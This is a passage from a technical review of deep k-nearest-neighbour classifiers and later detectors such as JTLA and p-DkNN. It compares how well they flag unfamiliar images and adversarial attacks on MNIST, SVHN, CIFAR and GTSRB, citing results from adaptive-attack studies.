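Here $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix shared by all classes, and the score depends on the distance to the nearest class. In the ImageNet tests of Sun and colleagues, this method wrongly accepted 87% of unfamiliar images. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, trace much of its unreliability to differences in the lengths of representations. They divide each representation by its length before computing distances, the same step that had proved critical for neighbour distance.

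In tests on 44 ImageNet models, the corrected version outperformed neighbour search based on cosine similarity. With one large model, it accepted only 18.4% of the images in NINCO, a hand-picked set of near out-of-distribution images, at a threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution images. The method stores one average per class and one matrix, so it needs no training examples at test time. Unlike DkNN, it therefore can't show a user the examples behind a warning.

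Most of these detectors use only the last hidden layer. Müller and Hein note that the original Mahalanobis method of 2018 also used lower layers, but that researchers have since moved to the last one. *MM++* (2026) uses several layers again. It joins normalised representations from the last hidden layer and selected earlier ones, then computes a single Mahalanobis distance, whereas DkNN counts neighbours' labels in each layer.

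Good results on these benchmarks may not carry over to specialised images. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that distance-based detectors, including those that use neighbour distance, perform worse when all the training images come from one narrow domain, such as medical scans, satellite pictures or industrial inspection photos. CIFAR and ImageNet contain many kinds of scenes and objects, so tests on them do not reveal this problem.

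## Adversarial images and the argument that layers must disagree

An out-of-distribution image gets high credibility only if its neighbours happen to share a label. An attacker can search for changes to an image that make them share one. Papernot and McDaniel argued that such changes would usually have to be visible. Their argument has five steps:

1. An adversarial image differs only slightly from the original, so at the start of the network it is still close to images of its true class.
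2. If the network misclassifies the image, some layer must have moved its representation from the true class to the wrong one.
3. The neighbours before and after this switch therefore have different labels.
4. These mixed labels raise nonconformity and lower credibility.
5. To get a wrong label with high credibility, an attacker must also change the neighbours at the first layers. Those layers respond to simple visible features, so this would alter what the picture shows.

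Papernot and McDaniel illustrate this disagreement between layers with an altered picture of a panda, whose nearest neighbours are pandas in the early layers and school buses in the later ones. If they are right, attacks on DkNN remain possible, but only with changes that a person could notice.

Carlini and Wagner had already given reason for caution in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), where they bypassed ten detection methods and concluded that the properties researchers believed to be intrinsic to adversarial examples were not.

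### Attacks that ignore the defence

Papernot and McDaniel began with three standard attacks on the network alone:

- FGSM is the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which shifts every pixel by the same amount.
- BIM repeats this in many smaller steps, within the same overall limit.
- CW, named after Carlini and Wagner, looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. *AdvScan* (2026) notes that it needs much more computation than the other kind of attack but can be more effective against defences.

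FGSM and BIM could change each pixel value, which ranges from 0 to 1, by up to 0.25 on MNIST, 0.05 on SVHN and 0.1 on GTSRB. The table shows the share of adversarial images that each classifier still labelled correctly.

| Dataset | Attack | Network alone | DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| MNIST | BIM | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | CW | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | FGSM | 9.3% | 28.6% |
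| SVHN | BIM | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| SVHN | CW | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| GTSRB | FGSM | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| GTSRB | BIM | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| GTSRB | CW | 3.0% | 74.5% |

DkNN did better in all nine cases, but it still misclassified more than 80% of the BIM images on every dataset. It recovered the true label most often under CW, the attack that makes the smallest changes. With the settings used here, CW only had to move an image just across the network's final decision boundary. The representation at earlier layers hardly changes, so most neighbours still come from the true class, and DkNN predicts that class. BIM keeps altering the image after the label has changed, so neighbours come from the wrong class at more layers. Papernot and McDaniel suggest that BIM images pick up some characteristics of the wrong class, which would also explain why they often fool other networks.

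The CW results are therefore less impressive than they look. An attacker who knows about DkNN can simply make a larger change.

Papernot and McDaniel relied on credibility for the images that DkNN still got wrong. On traffic signs, credibility was below 0.5 for most adversarial images, whereas the network often gave FGSM and BIM images a wrong label with a softmax confidence above 0.9. When credibility was high, DkNN had often recovered the true label. However, a threshold of 0.5 could reject too many clean images to be practical. Papernot and McDaniel did not measure how many adversarial images would pass a threshold that accepts most clean images.

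Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, compared detectors on larger networks. These are DkNN's AUROCs for telling clean images from adversarial ones, where PGD is a close relative of BIM:

| Familiar data | FGSM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62% | 51% | 62% |
| ImageNet | 89% | 78% | 69% |

On CIFAR-10, DkNN did little better than guessing, even though the attacks did not target it. The ImageNet results are much better, so the dataset's difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Yun and colleagues also list DkNN among the methods that need adversarial examples for training. The 2018 method does not need them, so they may have tested a different version.

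### Where the labels change

An altered image is close to its original, but its neighbours don't necessarily belong to its true class, although they mostly do on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, even ordinary photographs often have first-layer neighbours whose labels differ from the prediction. An attack therefore has little agreement to reduce at that layer, and mixed labels are too common to lower credibility much.

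The evidence for a switch between layers is better. Papernot and McDaniel found that the neighbours of adversarial images had a wider variety of labels than those of clean images at the lower layers, and that fewer of those neighbours had the label the network predicted. This second difference was largest for the CW attack.

Later papers also describe a switch, but they differ on how sudden it is. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) describes features that drift gradually from the correct class to the wrong one. It therefore classifies suspected adversarial images by a vote among intermediate layers, excluding the last few.

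Yun and colleagues found more abrupt changes. They compared the representations of each image before and after an attack, and measured how much the difference grew from one layer to the next. Across 12 combinations of datasets and networks, the largest jump accounted for 70% of the total growth on average. In 88% of attacked images, at least one jump exceeded the normal range for harmless changes, compared with 4% of images that had only been cropped, flipped or made noisy. This comparison needs the clean original, which a detector doesn't have.

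For DkNN, the position of the switch matters more than its speed. Suppose that a network has four layers, k is 75, and all the neighbours change from the true class to the same wrong class at once:

| Layers before the switch | Votes for the true class | Votes for the wrong class | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 225 | 75 | True label |
| 2 | 150 | 150 | Tie |
| 1 | 75 | 225 | Wrong label |

A late switch, the kind CW tends to cause, leaves the true class with a majority. After an early switch, the first layer's 75 neighbours still vote for the true class, but the other three layers outvote them. The only remaining protection is the effect of those 75 votes on credibility.

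Wang, Chen and Hero (2021), in *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors*, found that nearest neighbours at deeper layers classified clean CIFAR-10 images more accurately but attacked ones much less accurately. They then ran DkNN on only two of the later layers, out of three convolutional layers on MNIST and five blocks of layers on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy on clean images was 98.8% on MNIST and 91.8% on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy under attack was 0.06% on both, even though the attack targeted only the network's own output. The early layers therefore seem to provide most of DkNN's resistance to attack, but they are also the least accurate on clean photographs.

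An attack also doesn't have to cause disagreement. *Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners* (2026) proposes a defence that looks for disagreement among several networks, but cautions that an attack may make the networks agree confidently on a wrong prediction, which a check for disagreement alone might not reject.

### The adaptive test of 2018

Papernot and McDaniel also tested an attack designed for DkNN. It altered each image so that its first-layer representation resembled that of a particular image from another class. The attack changed DkNN's label for 19.6% of MNIST images with pixel changes of up to 0.3, and for 70.0% of SVHN images with pixel changes of up to 0.1.

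They replied to the SVHN figure that the successful images had become ambiguous to people, or even showed the digit that DkNN predicted. They published examples in test-set order and questioned the usual practice of defining adversarial examples by a limit on pixel changes. If an image within the limit looks like another digit, a classifier shouldn't have to keep the original label.

This is a reasonable point about the examples, but Papernot and McDaniel did not ask people to label the images, so nobody knows how many were ambiguous. The attack may also have caused the ambiguity. Making an image resemble one particular 5 is likely to draw parts of a 5 into it. But DkNN only counts the neighbours' labels, so an attacker needs enough neighbours from the wrong class and doesn't have to match any one of them closely. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* makes the same criticism.

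The low success rate on MNIST is also weak evidence of robustness. Most attacks follow gradual changes in a classifier's output, so they don't work directly on a neighbour count. An attack can fail because it is badly suited to the defence, even when easy adversarial examples exist.

### A stronger attack on MNIST

In that 2019 paper, Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt the MNIST version of DkNN with its original settings. Their attack uses a smooth approximation of the neighbour count to move an image towards training examples of a wrong class at all layers at once. They assumed the attacker knows the network, the training data and the calibration set.

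The table compares this attack with their reimplementation of the 2018 attack. Total change is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. A total change of 3.4 is the same as changing each of the 784 pixels by 0.12.

| Images | DkNN accuracy | Mean credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.83% | 0.66 |
| 2018 attack, pixel changes up to 0.2 | 88.91% | 0.08 |
| 2019 attack, pixel changes up to 0.2 | 17.44% | 0.10 |
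| 2018 attack, total change about 3.4 | 50.04% | 0.14 |
| 2019 attack, total change about 3.4 | 0.59% | 0.38 |

Mean credibility for the attacks is calculated from successful attacks only. The 2019 attack reduced DkNN's accuracy to zero with pixel changes of up to 0.3. In Papernot and McDaniel's test, the earlier attack had succeeded on 19.6% of images at the same limit, so most of DkNN's apparent robustness came from the weakness of that attack.

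Sitawarin and Wagner show the five nearest neighbours at each of the four layers for an image of a 6, before and after the attack. Before the attack, all 20 neighbours were 6s. Afterwards, the first layer's neighbours were still generally 6s, but most of those at the later layers were 5s, including almost all at the last. Papernot and McDaniel had predicted this disagreement between layers, but DkNN still classified the image as a 5 because the 5s at the later layers outnumbered the 6s.

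Attacks that limited the change to each pixel usually spread their changes over the whole image without noticeably altering its meaning, with exceptions such as 4s whose tops had closed so that a person might read them as 9s. Attacks that limited the total change more often altered the strokes, for example by fading the line that distinguishes a 6 from a 5. These are Sitawarin and Wagner's own judgements, which they again did not test on people.

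### What a credibility threshold costs

Most of the successful attacks had a credibility below 0.1, so a threshold at that value would catch them. It would also reduce accuracy on clean images from 98.83% to 91.15%, counting every rejected image as an error. This loss is consistent with the false-alarm bound, which allows DkNN to flag up to about 10% of clean images at this threshold.

Even then, 28% of the successful attacks passed at a pixel limit of 0.2, and 43% passed at 0.3. At these limits, about 23% and 43% of all attacked images would get a wrong label without a warning. Sitawarin and Wagner did not design the attack to maximise credibility and made little effort to tune it, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

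They expected a threshold to be even less attractive on SVHN and GTSRB, where more clean images have low credibility. But the false-alarm bound applies equally to those datasets. Missed attacks would probably be the greater problem. On SVHN, a label with half of the votes has a credibility of about 0.09, so an attack needs little more than half of the votes to pass.

Sitawarin and Wagner nevertheless concluded that credibility was a more robust signal than softmax confidence. This is plausible for attacks that aim only to change the label, because they often produce very high softmax confidence and usually low credibility. But Sitawarin and Wagner compared different attacks on DkNN and did not include a softmax threshold with the same false-alarm rate. A fair comparison would also need an attack aimed at each score, since an attacker who knows a system uses credibility will try to raise it.

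### Does high credibility require a visible change?

Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, improved the attack and measured how small the changes could be. They also tested adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples as well as clean ones. For each classifier, they attacked 100 MNIST digits that it had classified correctly:

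| Classifier | Accuracy on clean images | Mean total change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.8% | 1.40 |
| DkNN | 98.8% | 1.75 |
| Nearest neighbours on raw pixels | 96.7% | 2.19 |
| DkNN on an adversarially trained network | 97.7% | 2.46 |
| Adversarially trained network alone | 96.5% | 2.83 |

DkNN increased the change to an image needed to fool the classifier by about a quarter, while adversarial training doubled it. Nearest neighbours on raw pixels was also harder to fool than DkNN, but somewhat less accurate. All these figures are upper limits, because a better attack might find smaller changes. The two networks without neighbours were tested with a different attack, so small differences may not mean much.

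Adding DkNN to the adversarially trained network appeared to make it less robust. Wang and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where an adversarially trained network classified 31.6% of attacked images correctly on its own and 46.7% with DkNN. But their attack ignored the neighbours, so some of that improvement would probably disappear under an adaptive attack.

Adversarial images made with the smallest changes had very low credibility, so Sitawarin and Wagner also searched for images with many more neighbours from the wrong class. When at least about 98% of the neighbours came from that class, credibility was 0.275 or higher and the mean total change was 3.39. When all the neighbours did, credibility was 1 and the mean change was 4.03, more than twice the minimum. Sitawarin and Wagner describe changes of this size as clearly visible and containing features of the wrong digit.

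This is the best evidence for the last step of Papernot and McDaniel's argument. Sitawarin and Wagner thought credibility could be a good filter for this kind of attack on MNIST, but warned that a better attack might prove them wrong.

In the 2019 experiment, successful attacks with pixel changes of up to 0.2 usually left the digit's meaning intact, although their mean total change was 3.48, about the same as the 3.39 here. A person might notice a grey haze over the image and still read the digit correctly. High credibility on MNIST may therefore require a noticeable change, but not one that makes the wrong label reasonable. In an automated system, where nobody looks at the images, a change that is merely noticeable would not excuse the error.

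### Detection under adaptive attack

In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Fort and Lakshminarayanan revived the idea that an attack can't fool all layers together. They trained a simple classifier on each layer's representation and attacked one layer at a time. Accuracy at the attacked layer fell to zero, but accuracy at distant layers fell much less. They concluded that combining the layers' predictions would make a single network more robust.

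Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, attacked the combined layers instead of a single layer. Their attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 11%, from 62% under a standard set of attacks, and on CIFAR-100 to 14%, from 48%. (These figures correct a bug in the first version of the evaluation, which had allowed changes ten times too large.) The rule for combining layers had made it hard to find adversarial images with standard attacks, much as neighbour counts do in DkNN. A defence may therefore still fail when all its layers are attacked together, even if an attack on one layer leaves the others intact.

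There is also a general reason to doubt strong claims about detectors. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that withstands changes up to a distance $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes up to $\epsilon/2$. The classifier works as follows:

1. It receives an image that an attacker has moved by at most $\epsilon/2$.
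2. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier uses the detector's label.
3. If not, it searches within $\epsilon/2$ of the image for any other image that the detector accepts, and uses that label.

If the detector accepts the original image, the search always succeeds, because the original is within range. Any image it finds is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from the original, and a robust detector correctly labels every image it accepts within this distance. The search would take far too long in practice, but the classifier needs no more training data than the detector. The theorem is therefore useful for checking published claims. For example, a detector that is 90% robust on CIFAR-10 to pixel changes of 8/255 implies a classifier that is 90% robust to changes of 4/255. The best classifier known at the time reached about 79%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and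 found that 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known.

Recent evaluations show the same gap between non-adaptive and adaptive attacks. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors between networks, notes that attackers can often bypass detectors that seemed reliable against non-adaptive attacks. The detector of Yun and colleagues looks for inconsistencies between layers without using neighbours. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 99.85% against FGSM and 99.99% against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Yun and colleagues then attacked the classifier and detector together, changing pixels by up to 8/255. With the detector set to a 5% false-alarm rate, the system correctly classified or flagged only 21% to 23% of the images that the classifier had got right before the attack. Accepting false alarms on half of all clean images raised this to between 69% and 75%.

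With an adversarially trained classifier, the same system reached 93%. This figure again leaves out images the classifier got wrong from the start. If the classifier labelled about 86% of clean images correctly, as Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained network did, the rate over all images would be about 80%, or slightly less after false alarms. Tramèr's theorem would then imply a classifier about as robust as the best one known in 2021, so the result is strong but not implausible.

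In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked several detectors directly, with pixel changes of up to 8/255. They set each detector to flag about 5% of clean images. The table shows the share of successful attacks that each detector accepted. STL-10 contains photographs of animals and vehicles.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
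| Energy, a score based on all the logits | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Classifier trained on activations | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Verifier trained against attacks on itself | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the AUROC of softmax confidence fell to 2.7%, so attacked images nearly always received higher confidence than clean ones. Detectors that used the network's internal representations did no better. The verifier, a second network that checks the first one's predictions, did better because it was trained on attacks designed to fool it. Without this training, it accepted 99.8% of attacks in a test on CIFAR-10. Its resistance also depended on the type of attack. Under a CW-style attack that limited the total change instead of the change to each pixel, it accepted 96% of attacks on CIFAR-10, 95% on SVHN and 38% on STL-10.

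The 28% and 43% of attacks that passed DkNN's threshold in 2019 are lower than most of these figures, but the comparison is misleading because Vashagh and Razavi-Far aimed each attack at the detector's own score, while the 2019 attack aimed only to change DkNN's label. The 2019 attack also had to fool DkNN on MNIST, where early layers separate the classes unusually well.

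## Later tests that replace the vote count

DkNN's vote total doesn't record which layers or classes the votes came from, or how far away the neighbours were. Two later methods keep the neighbour search at every layer but replace the total with statistical tests. JTLA tests whether the mix of neighbour labels is typical, and p-DkNN compares the neighbours' distances.

### Comparing label counts with the usual mix

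JTLA, the method of Raghuram and colleagues, uses labelled examples that the network did not train on. From these it estimates the usual mix of neighbour labels for each layer and each predicted class. Suppose k is 10, and at some layer the neighbours of ordinary photographs classified as "cat" are 80% cats, 15% dogs and 5% horses. The expected counts are then 8, 1.5 and 0.5. For a new photograph classified as "cat", JTLA measures the deviation from these counts with a likelihood-ratio statistic:

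$$T = \sum_i k_i \ln \frac{k_i}{k \, \pi_i}$$

Here $k_i$ is the number of neighbours from class $i$, and $\pi_i$ is that class's usual share. With eight cats and two horses, $T = 8 \ln(8/8) + 2 \ln(2/0.5) = 2.77$. Other mixes give these values:

| Cats, dogs, horses | Votes against "cat" | $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 2, 0 | 2 | 0.58 |
| 8, 0, 2 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 10, 0, 0 | 0 | 2.23 |

DkNN treats the first two rows alike, although two horses among the neighbours are much more unusual than two dogs. Raghuram and colleagues describe DkNN's count as a special case of their statistic with only two categories, neighbours that have the label and neighbours that don't. The third row shows another difference. DkNN gives its best score to an input with unanimous neighbours, while JTLA treats unanimity as a deviation if ordinary inputs rarely have it. This could help against an attack that pushes an image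 too far into the wrong class, but it could also make some very easy images look anomalous.

For each layer, JTLA then converts $T$ into a p-value, the share of ordinary inputs with the same predicted class whose statistic at that layer is at least as large. On a dataset like CIFAR-10, neighbours with mixed labels are common at the first layer and hardly matter there, but the same mix at the last layer gives a low p-value.

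The statistic still ignores distance. An unfamiliar image passes if its neighbours have the usual mix of labels, however far away they are.

### Combining p-values from several layers

Fisher's method combines the p-values $p_1, \dots, p_L$ of $L$ layers by adding their logarithms:

$$F = -2 \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ln p_\ell$$

If the p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, $F$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $2L$ degrees of freedom, which gives the combined p-value. An alternative is the harmonic mean, $L / \sum_\ell (1/p_\ell)$. p-DkNN uses a third rule, twice the arithmetic mean. The rules can disagree widely:

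| P-values at four layers | Fisher | Harmonic mean | Twice the arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.001, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.021 | 0.004 | 0.75 |

Fisher's method treats four mildly unusual layers as strong evidence, which is right if the layers are independent. But each layer computes its representation from the one before, so an image that looks unusual at one layer tends to look unusual at the next. In the extreme case, all four layers always have the same p-value. All four values are then 0.1 or lower for 10% of ordinary inputs, but Fisher's method combines four values of 0.1 into a p-value of 0.018, less than a fifth of the true rate.

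The harmonic mean of the layers' p-values is less sensitive to dependence between them, and a single very low p-value can dominate it. Vovk and Wang showed that twice the arithmetic mean is a valid p-value under any dependence. However, one layer with an extreme p-value barely affects it.

Dependence between layers matters less if the combined value is used only as a score. JTLA can set its threshold on ordinary inputs so that it flags, say, 5% of them, even if Fisher's formula doesn't give a correct probability. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) gives a stricter procedure, which limits false alarms for a given calibration set however the layers depend on each other.

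Fisher's method did slightly better than the harmonic mean in tests by Raghuram and colleagues. They measured average precision, which summarises over all thresholds what share of the flagged images are adversarial. Under the PGD attack, Fisher's method scored 73.8% on SVHN and 77.1% on CIFAR-10, while the harmonic mean scored 73.0% and 76.1%. Adding joint p-values for pairs of layers made no significant difference. A variant that tests the statistics of all layers as one vector did worse, at 71.6% and 74.4%, perhaps because it had only 500 to 5,000 examples per class to learn from.

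The same experiments support using several layers. With only the final layer, average precision under PGD fell to 63.5% on SVHN and 74.0% on CIFAR-10. For the CW attack on CIFAR-10, the final layer alone did as well as all the layers together, which makes sense because that attack works on the final layer's scores.

### Different scores for outliers and attacks

For unfamiliar images, JTLA flags an input if its combined p-value for the predicted class is low. An adversarial image offers a second clue, because it started out as an ordinary member of another class. JTLA therefore also computes a combined p-value for every class as the possible true class, and uses

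$$S = \ln \frac{\text{largest p-value among the other classes}}{\text{p-value for the predicted class}}$$

Suppose an attacker alters a 6 so that the network classifies it as a 5. If the p-value is 0.01 for "5" and 0.4 for "6", the score is ln(0.4/0.01) = 3.7. An ordinary 5 might have a p-value of 0.5 for "5" and a highest p-value of 0.001 among the other digits, which gives −6.2. On SVHN under PGD, scoring inputs this way raised average precision from 70.8% to the 73.8% reported above.

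### JTLA compared with other detectors

Raghuram and colleagues compared JTLA with DkNN, Trust Score, a multi-layer Mahalanobis detector and, for attacks only, two more specialised methods. Trust Score, which they applied to the last hidden layer, compares an input's distances to the dense regions of each class. JTLA, DkNN and Trust Score used only ordinary images. The Mahalanobis detector also used known anomalies to train a classifier that weights the layers.

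The tests on unfamiliar images paired MNIST with NotMNIST, and CIFAR-10 with both SVHN and CIFAR-100. JTLA outperformed DkNN and Trust Score in every case, but the Mahalanobis detector outperformed JTLA. The Mahalanobis detector's training data included outliers from half of the classes in each outlier dataset. The test used outliers from the other half of the classes, along with some images of random noise, so many of the test outliers were very similar to images the detector was trained on.

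Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, show how much that advantage can matter. They trained the same kind of Mahalanobis detector for networks that classify CIFAR-100 images. With an image transformer, the detector's AUROC on photographs of places was 99% when it had trained on such photographs, but 3%, far worse than guessing, when it had trained on house numbers. On house numbers, the AUROC fell from 95% to 51%. With an older convolutional network, it fell only from 88% to 82% on house numbers and did not fall on places. JTLA's loss to this detector is therefore not a reason to prefer the detector when nobody knows what the outliers will look like.

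On adversarial images, JTLA had the highest average precision in almost all tests on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, while DkNN did well in some and poorly in others. The results on MNIST were more mixed, and Trust Score sometimes did as well as JTLA or better.

One attack on neighbour-based defences smooths the neighbour counts, adds them up over the layers, and alters the image to lower the total for the true class relative to the wrong one. It essentially targets DkNN's vote and does not try to make the mix of labels at each layer look normal, as an attacker would have to do to avoid JTLA's test. Even so, JTLA with Fisher's method got much worse on MNIST as the changes to the image grew larger. The vector variant did best there, but the attack had to fool only the Fisher version. JTLA's resistance to a fully adaptive attack is therefore unknown.

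JTLA was also faster than DkNN. It scored one fold of CIFAR-10 in 2.7 minutes, compared with 12 for DkNN, and one fold of SVHN in 6.4 minutes, compared with 23.5. Raghuram and colleagues compressed the representations for JTLA, from as many as 65,536 numbers per layer to at most 590, but left them at full size for DkNN. The same compression would presumably speed up DkNN.

### Testing distances between classes

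p-DkNN, by Dziedzic and colleagues, uses the distances that both DkNN and JTLA discard. In its full form, it works as follows:

1. At each layer, it finds the k nearest examples in a labelled validation set, by straight-line distance.
2. An analysis of variance (ANOVA) tests whether the average distance differs between the classes among these neighbours.
3. If it does, t-tests compare the classes two at a time to find out which is closer.
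4. p-DkNN corrects the p-values for the number of tests, then combines them over layers and over rival classes by taking twice the mean.
5. If the lowest combined p-value is below a threshold, p-DkNN accepts the input and predicts the class with the largest effect size, a measure of how much closer that class is. Otherwise it abstains.
6. Before giving the prediction, it checks that the input is not too far from the examples of the predicted class.

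Suppose the cats among an input's neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 3 and the dogs at 5, 6 and 7. The means are 2 and 6, and the variance within each group is 1. The t-statistic is

$$t = \frac{6 - 2}{\sqrt{1/3 + 1/3}} = 4.9$$

and the p-value is 0.004. This is strong evidence that the input is closer to the cats, so p-DkNN would tend to accept it as a cat. If the two groups were at similar distances, the p-value would be high and p-DkNN would abstain.

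p-DkNN reverses the null hypothesis, so it abstains by default and accepts a prediction only when the p-value is low. In DkNN and JTLA, a low p-value is instead a warning.

### Why the distance check is necessary

If the input moves far away, so that each of the six distances grows by 20, the cats are at 21, 22 and 23 and the dogs at 25, 26 and 27. The difference between the means is still 4 and the variances are still 1, so the p-value is still 0.004. The t-test can detect that one class is closer than the other, but not that both are far away.

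The last step of p-DkNN deals with such inputs. For each layer, it constructs the convex hull of the predicted class, the smallest region without dents that contains all the class's examples, and rejects an input that lies too far outside. The synthetic test in which DkNN accepted a whole distant cluster shows how much this matters. The table also covers a small cluster halfway between two training clusters. Every method accepted 96.5% of ordinary points.

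| Method | Distant cluster accepted | In-between cluster accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 100% | 91.5% |
| DkNN | 100% | 99.9% |
| JTLA (earlier version) | 97.5% | 87.1% |
| Trust Score | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| p-DkNN | 0% | 0% |

All of p-DkNN's rejections in the distant cluster came from the hull check, so the t-tests alone would have accepted every point there. The hull check also produced 47% of the rejections in the in-between cluster. JTLA accepted nearly all the distant points because it still relies on labels, and Trust Score rejected most of them because it uses distance. DkNN's result on the in-between cluster is more surprising, since a vote should have some chance of detecting ambiguity. The network may have mapped most of these points to one side of the boundary between the classes.

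Hulls work well in two dimensions, but in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost every new image lies outside the hull of its class. The allowed distance from the hull then determines the result, so the check becomes another distance threshold.

### Do the neighbours meet the tests' assumptions?

A t-test compares the means of two samples, but p-DkNN selects its samples by distance, the same quantity it then tests. It uses only the k nearest examples, so every distance is below the same cutoff and a distant class is represented by its closest members. Dziedzic and colleagues chose to restrict the test to neighbours because a class can surround an input or stretch far away from it, which would make an average over the whole class misleading.

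As a side effect of this selection, p-DkNN makes little use of the number of neighbours in each class. Suppose 90 cats and 10 dogs are scattered evenly around an input. Both groups then have the same distribution of distances, so the t-test gives no basis for preferring cats, and p-DkNN would usually abstain. DkNN's vote, which ignores the distances, would decisively favour cats.

The test also needs at least two neighbours from each class. Ordinary images often have neighbours from only one class at the later layers, so the method needs extra rules for missing comparisons. Dziedzic and colleagues tried removing a class from consideration if it had no neighbours at some layer. This version rejected only 0.4% of clean MNIST digits, but only 44% of NotMNIST letters. The other 56% had a p-value of 0, the strongest possible support, because a unanimous vote again counted as certainty when no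 rival class remained.

With more neighbours, even a small gap between two classes becomes statistically significant, whether the input is a digit or a letter. A strict threshold therefore doesn't keep outliers out. On MNIST, p-DkNN accepted 18.2% of letters even though its threshold was only 0.0019.

### Results at equal acceptance rates

Dziedzic and colleagues also ran the comparison that was missing in 2018 by setting softmax confidence, DkNN and p-DkNN to accept nearly the same share of clean images and counting how many unfamiliar images each accepted. They used networks with the 2018 architecture.

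| Familiar data (share accepted) | Unfamiliar images | Softmax | DkNN | p-DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (96%) | NotMNIST | 20.0% | 23.5% | 18.2% |
| MNIST (96%) | Fashion-MNIST | 6.8% | 30.0% | 17.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (91%) | NotMNIST | 77.4% | 41.4% | 40.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST (91%) | MNIST | 74.8% | 44.1% | 16.1% |
| SVHN (89–90%) | CIFAR-10 | 52.1% | 32.2% | 37.5% |
| SVHN (89–90%) | GTSRB | 54.5% | 33.0% | 36.2% |
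| GTSRB (89–90%) | CIFAR-10 | 16.9% | 28.1% | 26.9% |
| GTSRB (89–90%) | SVHN | 21.4% | 30.9% | 28.7% |

DkNN accepted far fewer outliers than softmax confidence on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, but more on MNIST and GTSRB. On MNIST, it accepted over four times as many pictures of clothing as softmax confidence did. Softmax confidence was also slightly better on the NotMNIST letters at equal acceptance rates, although the 2018 averages had suggested a large advantage for DkNN. The 2018 conclusion is better supported for the SVHN network and CIFAR-10 images.

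p-DkNN accepted fewer outliers than DkNN in six of the eight cases. Most of the differences are small, and on GTSRB p-DkNN also accepted slightly fewer clean images. The exceptions are Fashion-MNIST with digits and MNIST with clothing, where it cut the number of accepted outliers by 63% and 43%. On SVHN, DkNN was better.

Dziedzic and colleagues obtained these results with a reduced version of the method. They left out the ANOVA, the correction for multiple tests and the hull check, and searched for neighbours in the training set. They also gave most of the weight to the last layer (94% on MNIST), which makes the MNIST test close to a single-layer one. Their weighting formula also differs from Vovk and Wang's rule. It appears to divide the weighted average by the number of layers, which would make the p-values on MNIST four times too small to be valid. This doesn't make the comparison unfair,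 because they tuned the threshold to match the acceptance rates, but p-DkNN's statistical justification no longer applies to the version they tested on images.

The method was loosened because the strict version rejected too many ordinary images, including 10% of clean MNIST digits. The full method also needs a fairly large validation set at prediction time, which is a problem when labelled data are scarce.

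### Attacked images at equal acceptance rates

The same experiment included PGD and a feature attack, which imitates another image's internal representation, as the adaptive attack of 2018 did. With the same thresholds, these shares of attacked images passed:

| Data | Attack | Softmax | DkNN | p-DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD | 99.9% | 64.6% | 51.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | PGD | 100% | 69.3% | 57.5% |
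| SVHN | PGD | 100% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| GTSRB | PGD | 100% | 85.0% | 82.6% |
| MNIST | Feature | 0% | 44.2% | 16.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Feature | 47.1% | 71.6% | 38.9% |
| SVHN | Feature | 70.2% | 68.6% | 57.1% |
| GTSRB | Feature | 36.2% | 51.6% | 45.2% |

p-DkNN accepted fewer attacked images than DkNN in all eight cases. On SVHN and GTSRB, however, both methods let through more than 80% of PGD images, although PGD ignores the neighbours entirely.

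For the feature attack, comparing only acceptance rates exaggerates p-DkNN's advantage, because accepting an attacked image does no harm if the label is right. On MNIST, DkNN correctly labelled 73% of the attacked images it accepted, compared with 13% for p-DkNN. Of all attacked images, DkNN accepted 12% with a wrong label and p-DkNN accepted 14%. On the other three datasets, p-DkNN's share was 1 to 8 percentage points lower than DkNN's.

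Softmax confidence looks strong against the feature attack only because the attack does not target the output. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that PGD works better than the feature attack against an ordinary network, and report that feature attacks on both neighbour methods usually left the wrong digit visible in the background. But Sitawarin and Wagner had already improved on this kind of attack, so these figures probably understate what a determined attacker could do to either method.

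### Which of the two is better?

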